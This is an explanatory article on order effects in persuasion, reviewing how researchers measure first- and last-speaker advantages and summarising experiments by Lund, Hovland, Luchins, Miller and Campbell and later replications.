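# Primacy and recency in persuasion: whether the first or the last of two opposing speakers has the advantage

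## What a first-speaker or last-speaker advantage is, and how it is measured

Lawyers argue opposing cases before a jury, candidates do so before voters, and AI systems now do so before people who must choose between their arguments. One side has to speak first, and psychologists have asked since the 1920s whether the order itself affects the audience's opinion. An *order effect* is a difference in the audience's final opinion caused only by which side it heard first. It is a *primacy effect* if it favours the side heard first and a *recency effect* if it favours the side heard last.

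In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund thought he had found a "law of primacy" in persuasion, but later experiments did not support it as a general rule. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale University took up the question after the Second World War. Smith's encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* describes the results from that period as mixed, with many experiments showing a primacy effect, others a recency effect, and some neither. Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, a survey of the research up to that time, concluded that the findings seemed to rule out any universal principle of primacy. Since the effect can go either way, and the better argument may happen to come first, a researcher needs a measure that isolates the effect of order.

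### Speeches, points within a speech, and lists of words

The order in which two opposing sides speak is easy to confuse with the order in which one speaker arranges his own points. Cohen recounts that Hovland, Janis and Kelley separated the two problems in 1953. A single speaker can save the strongest arguments for the end, which is called a climax order, or open with them, which is called an anticlimax order. Hovland, Janis and Kelley expected the better order to depend on the audience. Opening with the strongest arguments should help when listeners have little interest in the subject, because it catches their attention. An audience that already wants to listen should respond better to a climax order, because a speech that starts with its best material raises expectations that the rest doesn't meet.

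Cohen tested how the order of points within one side's case affects persuasion. College students received a worrying message about problems with grading, along with information that grading "on the curve" (marking students relative to one another) would solve those problems. One group got the worrying message first and the other got the solution first. The group that got the worrying message first supported curve grading more, which Cohen thought was probably because the solution made little sense to people who had not yet seen a problem. Both groups heard only the case for curve grading, so the experiment does not show whether speaking before or after an opponent is an advantage.

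An experiment by Janis and Feierabend is a borderline case. They wrote two versions of a pamphlet on civil defence, one with the arguments in favour first and the other with the arguments against first. Readers who met the favourable arguments first were more willing to volunteer. But a single source presented both sides, and readers were unlikely to have already had the objections in mind, so this is not clearly a primacy effect between two sides, although it looks like one. According to Cohen, Janis and Feierabend thought that early favourable arguments strengthen a reader's inclination to agree, which then survives the objections if they are not too strong. A real opponent would not keep the objections weak. Petrinski's *Argumentative Aspects of the Primacy and Recency Effects*, which goes back to classical rhetoric, also separates the order of the speeches from the order of the information,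 and treats the structure of the argument as a further level.

In memory research, "primacy" and "recency" instead refer to better recall of the first and last words in a list. People who study a list and then recall as many words as they can, in any order, do worst on those in the middle. Hermann Ebbinghaus named this pattern the serial-position effect. A common explanation is that people rehearse the early words more often, which fixes them in long-term memory, while the last few words are still in working memory when the test begins. Ten to thirty seconds of arithmetic before the test pushes those last words out of working memory and shrinks their advantage.

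Both primacy and recency can occur in a list, because each is measured against the middle items. Two opposing speeches have no middle, and if one side gains from its position, the other loses by the same amount, so an audience as a whole can show primacy, recency or neither, but not both.

Opinion mostly does not seem to follow memory, so the side whose arguments people remember better is not necessarily the side they end up agreeing with. Cohen concluded that people do not remember a statement any better for having heard it first, although they are readier to believe it. Smith notes that memory alone did not strongly predict persuasion, even though his definition of a primacy effect combines attending to the first information, remembering it and being swayed by it. In one experiment of *Affect and Memory*, a dissertation, 32 students recalled the early items of a list of ten "good" nonsense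 words especially well, but showed no such advantage with a list of ten "bad" ones, so feeling does have some effect on recall. But the dissertation also cites past findings that people's overall impression of an imaginary person is not a simple function of the traits they can recall. Those findings concern short descriptions, and speeches may differ. Still, counting how many arguments listeners remember from each side measures recall, not an order effect on opinion.

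### Counterbalancing and the net recency score

*Message Order Effects in Persuasion* (Haugtvedt and Wegener, 1994) describes primacy as the greater influence of an initial message on final judgments. Taken literally, this description also covers a first speaker who has more influence only because she has the better case, which she would still have if she spoke second. Comparing both orders separates the effect of position from the strength of the case.

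Researchers separate the effect of order from the strength of the messages by *counterbalancing*, in which a random half of the audience hears message A and then message B, and the other half hears B and then A. Hovland and Mandell did this at Yale, giving half of their subjects the "pro" arguments first and the other half the "anti" arguments first. Each group hears both messages, so any difference in their strength is present in both groups and cancels out when researchers compare the groups.

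The *net recency score* is mean support for a side when it speaks last minus mean support for the same side when it speaks first. A positive score means recency and a negative score means primacy.

In a hypothetical debate over whether a town should close its main street to cars, side A wants to close it and side B wants to keep it open. Listeners mark their opinion on a scale from 0 (wholly with B) to 100 (wholly with A). Support for A averages 46 when A speaks first and 54 when A speaks last, so the score is 54 − 46 = +8, a recency effect of eight points. The score is the same for B, because support for B is 100 minus support for A, so B also averages 54 when it speaks last and 46 when it speaks first.

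Now give side A better arguments and change nothing else.

| Invented debate | Support for A when A speaks first | Support for A when A speaks last | Net recency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched sides | 46 | 54 | +8 |
| Stronger side A | 62 | 70 | +8 |

Order moves opinion by the same amount in both debates, but only in the even one does it decide who comes out ahead. The stronger side A wins from either position. One can put this more exactly. Averaged over the two orders, support for A is 50 in the even debate and 66 in the lopsided one, and speaking first or last moves it four points down or up. With a score of +8, then, order can reverse the result only if the average over both orders lies between 46 and 54. A recency effect is therefore no forecast that the last speaker will win. (Nor does an average above 50 guarantee a majority, since a few enthusiasts can pull a mean upwards.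 Where the audience votes, the same subtraction works on the percentage who side with A.)

A study that always puts A first cannot measure the advantage of speaking first or last. Suppose its listeners average 46 at the end. The sides may be evenly matched, with A losing four points by going first. A would then have averaged 54 if it had spoken last, for a score of +8. Or order may make no difference and A's case may be slightly weaker, so that A would have averaged 46 either way, for a score of 0. Or A's case may be considerably weaker, averaging 42 over the two orders, with going first adding four points. A would then have averaged 38 if it had spoken last, for a score of −8. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities, however many listeners it has, because they all hear the same order.

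Measuring opinion before and after each speech does not solve the problem in such a study either. Suppose opinion starts at 50, rises to 60 after A speaks and falls to 46 after B. The second speech moved people by 14 points and the first by only 10, which could be a recency effect, or B may have argued better. Similarly, in courts where the prosecution always opens, conviction rates cannot show whether opening helps the prosecution, however many trials one collects.

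Counterbalancing works even when one message is stronger than the other. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,124 homeopathy supporters. Some participants read first about individual studies that favoured homeopathy and then about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. Others read the same two texts in reverse order. The consensus is much stronger evidence, but because it came first for some people and last for others, its strength could not be mistaken for an effect of order. Two of the experiments also had a control group that read neither text. Comparison with this group shows how far the messages changed opinion, but not whether their order made a difference.

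The score is the difference between two averages, so it is subject to chance error in both. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points (a measure of how widely they scatter around the mean) and each group has 50 listeners, the standard error of the score is 20 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 4 points. An observed score of +8 is then consistent with a true score from about 0 to 16. With 200 listeners in each group, the standard error falls to 2 points and the range narrows to roughly 4 to 12. Small experiments can easily give different estimates of the size of an order effect, and sometimes of its direction, even when they are all sound.

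A score near zero may mean that speaking order had no effect on anyone, or that it moved half the listeners eight points towards the first speaker and the other half eight points towards the last. Distinguishing these cases requires breaking down the results by type of listener or topic.

Researchers need fewer participants if each person hears a series of topics, with the order of the sides switched from one topic to the next, but the score then depends on how many topics people have already heard. In a 1961 study summarised by Cohen, Anderson and Barrios gave people a series of communications from the same source, each with a favourable and an unfavourable part. Primacy was striking at the start and diminished as the series went on, perhaps because the participants lost interest or became more skilful at taking each communication as a whole. An average over a long series may therefore be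 a poor guide to how order affects an audience that hears one debate.

### Interval and delay

The description of any such experiment should include two lengths of time. The *interval* is the time between the first message and the second. The *delay* is the time between the second message and the measurement of opinion. If A speaks on 1 March and B on 8 March, and a pollster questions the audience that evening, the interval is a week and the delay is close to zero. If both speak on 1 March and the pollster questions the audience on 8 March, the interval is close to zero and the delay is a week.

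At the time of the poll, the age of the second message equals the delay between that message and the poll, and the first message is older by the interval between the two. If the speeches are a week apart and the poll immediately follows the second, the first speech is a week old and the second is fresh. If the speeches are back to back and the poll comes a week later, both are about a week old, and neither side has much of an advantage in the listeners' memory. Petrinski names two similar factors, the time between the messages and the time the audience has to decide. The time to decide is not quite the same as the delay, since a person may decide long before the poll.

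In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell varied both the time between the two messages and the time between the second message and the questionnaire. Cohen reports that they pointed out that most earlier experiments had presented the messages back to back and given the questionnaire immediately afterwards. A net recency score from such an experiment may not hold for a voter who hears the two candidates a week apart, or who hears both on the same night and votes a month later.

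In many debates and trials, the last speaker can also benefit from hearing the opponent first and answering him, while the first speaker has to guess what is coming. Counterbalancing does not remove this benefit when the advocates speak live, because the speeches change with the order. B can respond to what A said only when B speaks second. The score then combines the effect of replying with the effect of position. With fixed texts that do not answer each other, each message is the same in both orders, so the score reflects position alone.

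## The Yale experiments: taking a stand, warnings and interruptions

### Lund, Cromwell and the Yale replication

Frederick Lund drew his "law of primacy" from an experiment in which college students read arguments for and against three propositions. *Persuasion in the Courtroom* (Costopoulos, 1972), a survey of persuasion research for trial lawyers, lists the questions as whether all men should have equal political rights, whether a protective tariff was a wise policy for the United States, and whether monogamous marriage would remain the only socially accepted relation between the sexes. Lund counterbalanced the order of the two sides. His students answered an opinion questionnaire two days before reading, immediately after the first text, and immediately after the opposing text. This is *step-by-step judgment*, in which people form or state an opinion after each message.

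On all three questions the side that came first had the advantage. Welden's doctoral thesis, *The Effect on Attitudes and Retention of Message Order in Controversial Material* (1961), reports that opinion shifted towards the first text, whether it was for or against, and did not shift all the way back after the opposing one. In invented numbers, opinion might start at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, rise to 60 after A's text and fall only to 54 after B's. With the texts reversed it would end at 46, for a net recency score of 46 − 54 = −8. Welden adds that Lund did not calculate whether his differences were larger than chance would produce. Chance is a less likely explanation when the advantage appears in both orders, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

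Cromwell published the opposite result in 1950. His audience heard two speeches, one for and one against the same proposition, that raters had judged equally effective. The second speech had more influence whichever side it took. The speeches were recorded, so the last speaker's chance to reply does not explain the result. Costopoulos attributes it to memory, since people remember best what they heard last. But according to Welden, Cromwell measured only attitudes, so his experiment gives no evidence about what his listeners remembered.

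Lund's students read the arguments while Cromwell's listened to them, and that difference alone might matter. Welden looked for the explanation in the audience's existing attitudes, which neither Lund nor Cromwell had taken into account. He predicted that people who first meet the side they already agree with will end up with a more extreme opinion than people who first meet the opposing side. He reasoned that someone who has just heard the opposing side listens more objectively to his own, whereas someone who has just heard his own side finds the opposing side even more foreign.

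To test this, Welden gave 225 students a speech that discussed both sides of a local question equally, the fraternities and sororities at Kansas State University. Another 112 students served as a control group. The students did not know the speaker, and the introduction did not mention that a second side would follow. Order made a significant difference among students who had favoured fraternities from the start. It made no difference among those who had opposed fraternities, but Welden did not count them as a fair test because they were no longer opposed by the end. The students who had favoured fraternities also remembered more of the favourable material, regardless of which side came first.

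Welden's idea is that supporters end up more favourable when the "pro" side comes first, and opponents end up more hostile when the "con" side comes first. If so, everyone who already has a view shows primacy. The idea could therefore reconcile Lund's findings with Cromwell's only if Lund's students had arrived with opinions and most of Cromwell's had not.

Hovland and his Yale colleagues took up the disagreement in *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion* (1957), a volume of replications and new experiments. They asked which conditions lead to primacy and which to recency, and no longer tried to confirm a general law. For this volume, Hovland and Mandell repeated Lund's experiment, with both orders and an opinion questionnaire after each message. Cohen reports that some of their groups showed primacy but most showed recency. He does not give the group sizes or how many points opinion moved,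 so his account does not show whether the primacy groups differed from the rest for a reason or by chance.

Hovland and Mandell suggested two reasons why Lund's students might have behaved differently. The students may have been more motivated to learn the first text, and they may have become attached to the opinion they stated after reading it. Both ideas fit the setting, since the communicator in Lund's experiment was an instructor. Hovland, Janis and Kelley had wondered in 1953 whether a teacher addressing his own students was a special case. A student may study the first handout as something the teacher wants him to know, and then be puzzled by the one that contradicts it. But Hovland and Mandell were speculating after the fact. Testing the idea about stated opinions required an experiment in which people took a stand between the two messages.

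### Declaring an opinion between the two messages

Hovland, Campbell and Brock ran that experiment for the 1957 volume. (This Campbell is not the Donald Campbell of the timing studies.) They presented one side of a controversial issue without telling participants that they would later get the other side. Half of the participants then wrote down their opinions for publication, and the other half wrote theirs anonymously. Both groups next received the opposing side and gave their opinions again. The opposing side changed fewer minds among people who had written for publication, so publicly declaring a view had favored the side they met first.

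In an invented example, the first message moves both groups from 50 to 60, and the opposing message then lowers the anonymous group to 48 but the public group only to 55. Both groups got the same messages in the same order, so the seven-point difference is the effect of going public, not of the messages' strength or position.

Hovland and his co-authors explained the effect by social rewards and the need for approval. Someone who has put an opinion on record feels that he can't change it without seeming inconsistent or dishonest to people he expects to deal with again. If he answered anonymously, nobody can hold it against him if he changes his mind, so he can judge the second message on its merits.

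This explanation also accounts for the disagreement with Lund if his students thought that their instructor would read their questionnaires and know whose they were, because answering would then have been close to making a public statement. Students in Hovland and Mandell's replication had made no such statement, and most of the groups showed recency. The accounts by Cohen, Costopoulos and Welden do not establish whether Lund's students expected to be identified.

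The evidence that a private statement has no effect is weaker than the evidence that a public one does. Comparing public with anonymous answers shows only that public answers have a larger effect. To test whether an anonymous answer gives the first speaker a little protection, researchers need another group that writes nothing until both messages are over. Cohen's evidence that it gives none is that Hovland and Mandell's participants also answered anonymously after the first message, and the second message still influenced them.

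Later work on commitment supports the general idea and shows that factors other than publicity matter. Kiesler and Sakumura (1966), in *A Test of a Model for Commitment*, define commitment as the binding of a person to his own acts. They paid people different amounts to do something consistent with their existing beliefs, then gave them all a strong message on the other side. The better-paid people resisted the message less. Presumably a well-paid person can attribute the act to the money rather than to his beliefs, so it doesn't bind him. By the same logic, a listener who volunteers an opinion after the first speech should be harder to move than one who is paid to give it.

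If the social explanation is right, the effect of public commitment on resistance should also depend on how much a person cares about other people's expectations. Gopinath and Nyer (2009) confirmed this in two experiments, reported in *The effect of public commitment on resistance to persuasion*. An audience average may therefore hide a large effect on some listeners and almost none on others.

Commitment may protect what people do without protecting what they believe. *Behavior Change Mediated by Change in Belief* (1964), a report from the American testing organisation ETS, tries to explain why persuasive messages sometimes change a belief without changing the matching behaviour. This happened only among people who had committed themselves to an opposing position before the message. If the same holds for listeners who declare for the first speaker, some may privately come to agree with the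 last speaker and still vote as they said they would. A public show of hands and a secret ballot could then give different order effects for the same debate.

Hovland, Campbell and Brock's participants also did not know that a second side was coming. People at an announced debate do know, and many would probably refuse to commit themselves after one speech or say they were waiting to hear the rest. The experiment is a better model of someone who reads an article, posts an opinion about it and only later comes across the reply. It is also relevant to any procedure that makes people declare a position between the two speeches, such as a show of hands or an interim verdict by jurors. The first speaker then stands to gain from a public count, while the last speaker would be better off with a secret count or none.

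### Two descriptions of one person

Abraham Luchins contributed experiments in which people read two blocks of information he had written about a person they did not know. One block described the person as an introvert and the other as an extrovert, and the order varied between readers. They then picked adjectives to describe the person, wrote a short sketch of his personality and predicted how he would behave later. The block they had read first influenced their answers considerably more than the second, which is a primacy effect.

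In a comparable experiment, Luchins tried to weaken the primacy effect. He warned one group about "the fallibility of first impressions" before they read anything. A second group got the warning between the two blocks, and a third did arithmetic between the blocks. All three groups showed recency, which was strongest in the group warned at the start, weaker in the group warned between the blocks and weakest in the group that did arithmetic.

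| What Luchins added | Which block had more influence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The first |
| Arithmetic between the blocks | The second, by the smallest margin |
| Warning between the blocks | The second, by a larger margin |
| Warning before the first block | The second, by the largest margin |

The warning overcorrected for primacy. The net recency score rose from a negative number to above zero, whereas even-handed readers would have scored about zero, so the warning had replaced a primacy effect with a recency effect. Readers apparently knew that they should trust the first block less but could not judge how much less. A chairman who tells an audience not to make up its mind too early may therefore be helping the last speaker. Where possible, it would be safer to have half the audience hear the speakers in the other order.

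The early warning may have worked better than the late one because readers who had it from the beginning could treat the first block as provisional, whereas readers warned halfway had already formed an impression and had to revise it. Some readers may also have leaned towards the second block to please the psychologist, who gave a fairly broad hint about the answer he expected by stressing that first impressions mislead.

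The arithmetic gave readers no such hint, so its effect is more convincing, although it was the smallest. The sums may have given readers time to forget some of the first block, or they may have broken up what would otherwise have been a single text, so that the second block seemed like a fresh start. Luchins's comparison doesn't separate these explanations, but it suggests that when two speakers oppose each other, a break filled with unrelated activity reduces the first speaker's advantage.

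A speech about a tariff may not work like a description of a stranger. Asch (1946), who ran experiments on impressions of people similar to Luchins's, noted that it is quite hard to forget one's view of a person once it has formed. People also do not easily confuse half of one person with half of another, as they might confuse items from two lists. Someone who has read about a shy man will try to fit whatever comes next into the same character. If the man then chats happily with strangers, the reader may decide that he was in an unusually good mood that day. A listener doesn't need to reconcile the two sides of a tariff debate, because she can conclude that one of the speakers is wrong.

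The Luchins texts also differ from a debate in that both blocks came as one communication from one source. Readers had no reason to think that either block was false or biased, so they had to believe both, whereas listeners to a debate know that each speaker wants to win. This difference makes it hard to say how much of the primacy effect is due to the subject being a person.

Judgments of people do not always show primacy either. *Impression formation as a function of source credibility and order of presentation* (1968) describes two experiments in which undergraduates rated people, each described by a pair of contradictory sentences. In some conditions, each sentence was labeled with its supposed source's occupation. These experiments showed reliable recency. In the 1961 Anderson and Barrios series on personality impressions, which used sets of good and bad adjectives, primacy was striking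 at first and then faded. Luchins's result without warnings is therefore best taken as evidence about a continuous description from a single trusted source.

### When one source gives both sides

McGuire's chapter in the 1957 volume concerns a single communicator who has both welcome and unwelcome messages to deliver. People agreed with him more when the welcome messages came first. McGuire thought that welcome messages teach the audience to pay attention to the communicator, and that they keep doing so when he gets to the unwelcome ones. If he begins with the unwelcome messages, people are no longer listening closely when the welcome ones arrive.

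This reason for primacy depends on who is speaking. When one source presents both sides, the first part changes how people listen to the rest. When there are two speakers, the goodwill the first one earns may not carry over to his rival. A dull or disagreeable first speaker might even make the audience glad to hear somebody else. McGuire's experiment had no rival speaker, so it did not test these possibilities. It does mean that a teacher or a newspaper presenting both sides of a question may produce a different order effect than two advocates making the same arguments.

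Janis and Feierabend's civil defence pamphlets have the same limitation, and Cohen restricts their lesson to communicators with authority. Janis and Feierabend described readers as torn between wanting to volunteer and being put off (an approach-avoidance conflict), and thought that the early arguments in favour tipped them towards volunteering.

Hovland concluded from the 1957 experiments that order has more influence on people with a relatively weak desire to understand things than on people with strong "cognitive needs". Krugman (1965), who wrote about advertising, quotes this conclusion alongside Ebbinghaus's work on memory for nonsense syllables. He thought unimportant and meaningless material were alike in that what comes first and last matters a good deal. The 1957 volume covered both rival speakers and the order of points in one speaker's case, so Hovland's general conclusion does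 not by itself establish that the order of two rival speakers has more influence on indifferent listeners.

### Why reviewers gave up a general law

By the 1960s, researchers had a growing list of conditions but no theory that covered them. Cohen listed ten, including the timing of the measurement, the number of separate issues, warnings, interruptions and encouragement to take a stand. He considered acceptance the most important. He argued roughly that one side persuades us as long as we have not heard the other, and that hearing the second side makes us more critical. This is a plausible account of primacy, but it does not explain why most of Hovland and Mandell's groups showed recency.

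The psychologists Robert Lana and Ralph Rosnow tried to bring order to the list by classifying the topics. Lana ran experiments on the familiarity of an issue, on how controversial it is and on how interesting the audience finds it. Rosnow divided the conditions into those that tend to produce primacy, those that tend to produce recency and "free" ones that can do either. Costopoulos gives the resulting classification:

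| Tends towards primacy | Tends towards recency |
|---|---|
| Highly familiar issues | Moderately unfamiliar issues |
| Interesting subjects | Uninteresting subjects |
| Controversial topics | |
| Topics that are not salient (not prominent in the audience's mind) | Salient topics |

Real debates usually have features from both columns of the table. Before an election, taxation is familiar and controversial, which points to primacy, but it is also salient because everybody is thinking about it, which points to recency. The table doesn't show which effect would be stronger. It also links interesting topics to primacy and salient ones to recency, although one would expect an interesting topic to be salient too.

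In *Differential Effects of Complementary and Competing Variables in Primacy-Recency*, Rosnow, Holz and Levin (1966) proposed ranking variables by strength to deal with conflicts between them. They acknowledged that attempts to fit several variables into a single theoretical scheme had not been totally successful. Under their ranking, when a strong variable opposes a weak one, the result should go in the direction of the strong one. They combined variables known to push in the same direction, and variables known to push in opposite directions, and observed how people's attitudes formed. Their results suggested that the strength of the arguments belongs near the top of the ranking, while familiarity with the topic, delayed rewards and feelings displaced from something else belong near the bottom.

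The prominence of argument strength is a problem for the scheme. Costopoulos calls strength a free variable because the side with the stronger arguments has the advantage whether it goes first or last. An advantage that doesn't depend on position is not an order effect, so ranking strength alongside familiarity helps to predict which side will win but doesn't help a speaker choose between the first slot and the last. The remaining variables might help with that choice, but they include several of the weak ones. The ranking is also rough, with only a strong end, a middle and a weak end, so it can't settle cases where two variables from the same region favor different positions.

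Reviewers disagreed about which effect was the usual one. Lawson (1968), in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, accepted that primacy occurs only under certain conditions, yet asked why the first of two equally persuasive messages is more effective "under most conditions". Hovland and Mandell's groups had mostly shown recency. Both views could be right about the experiments they were based on, because the experiments differed in source, topic, timing and whether participants had to declare an opinion halfway. Miller and Campbell offered a way to reconcile these varied results with a constant primacy effect, because the immediate questionnaires in most earlier experiments could have masked the first speaker's advantage.

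## Forgetting and delay: Miller and Campbell's timing experiments

In their 1959 paper, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell assumed that a persuasive message pushes opinion towards its own side and then loses force along a forgetting curve. In their model, the opinion recorded on a questionnaire is the sum of the force the two messages have left. The curve comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory and found that people lose newly learned material quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If persuasion fades in the same way, an order effect can appear or disappear depending on when a researcher asks for opinions.

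### What forgetting alone predicts

Suppose two opposing messages each have a force of 10 when the listener has just heard them, and each loses half its force every week. (Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve is steeper at the start and flatter later, but halving keeps the arithmetic simple.) A message then has a force of 5 after one week and 2.5 after two. Miller and Campbell set the interval between the messages at either zero or one week, and the delay between the second message and the test at either zero or one week, which gives four conditions.

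| Condition | Force left in first message | Force left in second message | Second speaker's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No interval, no delay | 10 | 10 | about 0 |
| 2. No interval, one-week delay | 5 | 5 | about 0 |
| 3. One-week interval, no delay | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 4. One-week interval, one-week delay | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

An interval between the messages helps the last speaker because the first message has had longer to fade. A delay after the second message then shrinks that lead because both messages keep fading. The leads in conditions 1 and 2 are only approximately 0 because the first speech ends a little earlier even when the two are back to back. With a half-hour gap, the first message loses only 0.02 points on the halving curve. It would lose more on Ebbinghaus's steeper curve, giving the last speaker a small advantage in condition 1.

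The net recency score is twice the second message's lead over the first. If a listener's opinion equals the remaining force of A's message minus that of B's, then in condition 3 the opinion is 5 when A speaks last and −5 when A speaks first, so the score is 5 − (−5) = 10. Doubling the lead changes neither its sign nor the ranking of the four conditions.

If two opposing messages are equally strong and lose force in the same way, the first speaker can never have the advantage. Let f(t) be the force a message has left at age t. If the messages are separated by an interval i and opinions are measured after a further delay d, the second speaker's lead is f(d) − f(i + d). As long as messages only lose force with age, f(i + d) can't be larger than f(d), however steep the forgetting curve, so the lead is zero or positive.

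Giving one side better arguments doesn't change this. If A's message starts at 14 and B's at 6, again with a week between them and an immediate questionnaire, A leads by 14 − 3 = 11 when speaking last and by 7 − 6 = 1 when speaking first. A wins in both orders, but the net recency score is 10, the same as with equal messages.

A primacy effect therefore needs a further assumption. The first message might start out stronger, perhaps because listeners are more attentive at the beginning, or it might fade more slowly. The table shows the second speaker's lead if the first message starts at 12 instead of 10, and if it starts at 10 but keeps 70 per cent of its force each week while the second keeps 50 per cent.

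| Condition | Equal messages, equal decay | First message starts at 12 | First message keeps 70% a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No interval, no delay | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2. No interval, one-week delay | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 3. One-week interval, no delay | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4. One-week interval, one-week delay | 2.5 | 2 | 0.1 |

Conditions 1 and 2 distinguish the two assumptions. If the first speech starts out stronger, its speaker has an immediate advantage that then wears off, whereas if it fades more slowly, the speaker has no advantage at first but gains one during the delay.

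Miller and Campbell assumed that the first message fades more slowly than the second, according to *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (1988) by Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, who later borrowed the model. A questionnaire given right after the second message would then miss the first speaker's advantage, because the second message would not have had time to fade.

After back-to-back speeches, the first speaker's advantage grows for a while and then shrinks. With the rates in the table, it is 2 points after one week, peaks at about 2.4 after two weeks, and falls to 1.8 after four, because by then little of either message is left. An experiment with a very long delay could therefore find no order effect even if the assumption were correct.

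### The vaporizer trial

Miller and Campbell took their messages from the transcript of a real lawsuit in which the plaintiff sought damages over a defective vaporizer (a household device that gives off steam). According to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they gathered all the material supporting the plaintiff into one long block and all the material supporting the other side into another, whereas a real trial mixes the two. People then heard recordings of the blocks, so neither side could reply to the other.

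The opinion scores below are positive for recency and negative for primacy.

| Condition | Opinion score |
|---|---|
| 1. No interval, no delay | 0.06 |
| 2. No interval, one-week delay | −2.11 |
| 3. One-week interval, no delay | 1.67 |
| 4. One-week interval, one-week delay | −0.11 |

When the two blocks were presented back to back and the questionnaire followed immediately, order had practically no effect. A week's delay before the questionnaire alone favoured the side heard first, and a week's delay between the blocks alone favoured the side heard last. With both delays, the two effects roughly cancelled.

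Forgetting at equal rates explains the recency in condition 3 but not the −2.11 in condition 2. A stronger start for the first message doesn't explain the results either, because primacy should then have been greatest in condition 1, where the score was 0.06. The results do fit a first message that fades more slowly than the second. The scores closely follow the last column of the previous table, but that match means little because the 70 per cent rate in that column is invented. If the first message kept 80 per cent a week, it would still have a force of 6.4 after two weeks, against 5 for the second message, and condition 4 would show primacy as well. The experiment supports the assumption that the first message fades more slowly, but four scores are too few to establish how much more slowly.

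Based on the experiment, LibreTexts advises speaking first if your opponent follows immediately and the decision comes later, and speaking last if some time separates the speeches and the decision comes right after the second. This is sensible advice if the scores are typical, but they come from a single lawsuit about an appliance, on which most listeners presumably had no prior opinion. Ordinary forgetting is enough to justify speaking last after a long interval, but the advice to speak first depends on the extra assumption.

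Miller and Campbell also tested what people remembered. With a week between the blocks, people remembered much more about the side they had heard last, as a forgetting model predicts. But memory did not explain the changes in opinion. Miller and Campbell agreed with Carl Hovland that people's readiness to accept a message might matter as well as their memory of it.

### Two attempts to repeat the result

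Chester Insko varied the interval and the delay in finer steps in 1964. Wilson and Miller tested 320 students in 1968. The table shows their scores for the four conditions beside Miller and Campbell's.

| Condition | Miller and Campbell (1959) | Insko (1964) | Wilson and Miller (1968) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No interval, no delay | 0.06 | −0.60 | 17 |
| 2. No interval, one-week delay | −2.11 | 0.39 | about 0 |
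| 3. One-week interval, no delay | 1.67 | 1.44 | 16 |
| 4. One-week interval, one-week delay | −0.11 | 0.43 | 2 |

The three experiments used different scales, so a 16 in the last column does not mean ten times as much recency as a 1.67 in the first. Readers can compare only the signs of the scores and the patterns within each column.

Neither Insko nor Wilson and Miller reproduced the primacy after a delay that was the most striking result of 1959. In condition 2, Insko's score was slightly positive and Wilson and Miller's was about zero. These scores don't support Pratkanis and colleagues' claim that both experiments replicated the delayed primacy effect. Wilson and Miller did find that a delay removed a large recency effect, which could be called a shift towards primacy, but a score of zero means that the first speaker does only as well as the last.

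Within each column, the effect of delay is the average of two score differences, condition 2 minus condition 1 and condition 4 minus condition 3. The effect of interval is the average of condition 3 minus condition 1 and condition 4 minus condition 2. The model predicts that delay lowers the score and that an interval raises it.

| Experiment | Average change in score from a delay | Average change in score from an interval |
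|---|---|---|
| Miller and Campbell | −1.98 | +1.81 |
| Insko | −0.01 | +1.04 |
| Wilson and Miller | −15.5 | +0.5 |

Miller and Campbell found both influences. In Insko's four scores an interval increased recency, but the delay had no overall influence, because it raised the score by about one point when there was no interval and lowered it by about one point when there was. Wilson and Miller found the opposite. Delay nearly wiped out recency, while an interval made no difference worth mentioning. Each of the later experiments thus confirmed the half of the model that the other did not. (Insko's other intervals and delays lie between or beyond these four conditions, so the average is only a partial summary of his data.)

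Equal decay, with no extra assumption, fits the later data better than the version Miller and Campbell needed to fit their own. It predicts scores near zero in conditions 1 and 2, the highest score in condition 3 and a lower positive score in condition 4. Insko's scores roughly follow this pattern, and so do three of Wilson and Miller's four. The exception is their condition 1, in which the speeches were back to back and the questionnaire followed at once. The score there was 17, as large as the score after a week's interval, although the first message had hardly had time to fade.

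The steep early part of Ebbinghaus's curve may be responsible. If the first message loses most of its force within minutes, or if a new speech makes people forget it, another week weakens it only a little more. But the same should then have happened to the people who heard the vaporizer case, whose score in that condition was 0.06. The model does not explain why one audience should forget the first side almost at once and another should not.

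Chance is another possible explanation. If Wilson and Miller divided their 320 students evenly among four conditions and two orders, each group had 40 people, enough to detect a large recency effect but too few to settle a modest difference between conditions 1 and 3. Even so, the model's main distinguishing prediction is that recency grows with the interval, but recency was 17 without an interval and 16 with one.

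### Whether the first message fades more slowly

Research on memory gives some independent support to the idea that earlier material is retained better over time. In *Do learners predict a shift from recency to primacy with delay?*, Storm and Bjork (2016) had 60 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, read eight one-minute passages about regions of the world. Half read the passage about Antarctica first, and half read it last. They then wrote down as many facts about Antarctica as they could, either immediately or after half an hour of unrelated tasks.

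On the immediate test, students who had read about Antarctica last recalled more. After half an hour, those who had read about it first recalled more. Both differences were large for this kind of research (1.37 and 0.80 standard deviations), although each group had only 15 people. Oddly, the students who read the passage first recalled more after half an hour than similar students did on the immediate test.

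That last result is a problem for any model in which a message can only lose force. Storm and Bjork's explanation is that the later passages, which covered the same topics for other regions, interfered with students' recall of the first one. As that interference faded, the first passage became easier to recall again. On this account, each memory has a storage strength, which is how well a person has learned something, and a retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. The first passage had high storage strength but temporarily low retrieval strength.

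If opinions worked in the same way, a first speaker could gain an advantage over time even without slower fading, because his message would recover. The proof that equal decay never produces primacy holds only if messages never regain force. Caution is needed because the Antarctica passage had seven rivals, all built on the same plan, while the first speech in a debate usually has only one rival. More importantly, the students were recalling facts, and nobody had tried to persuade them. If opinion followed this pattern, both Insko and the team of Wilson and Miller should have found primacy after their delays.

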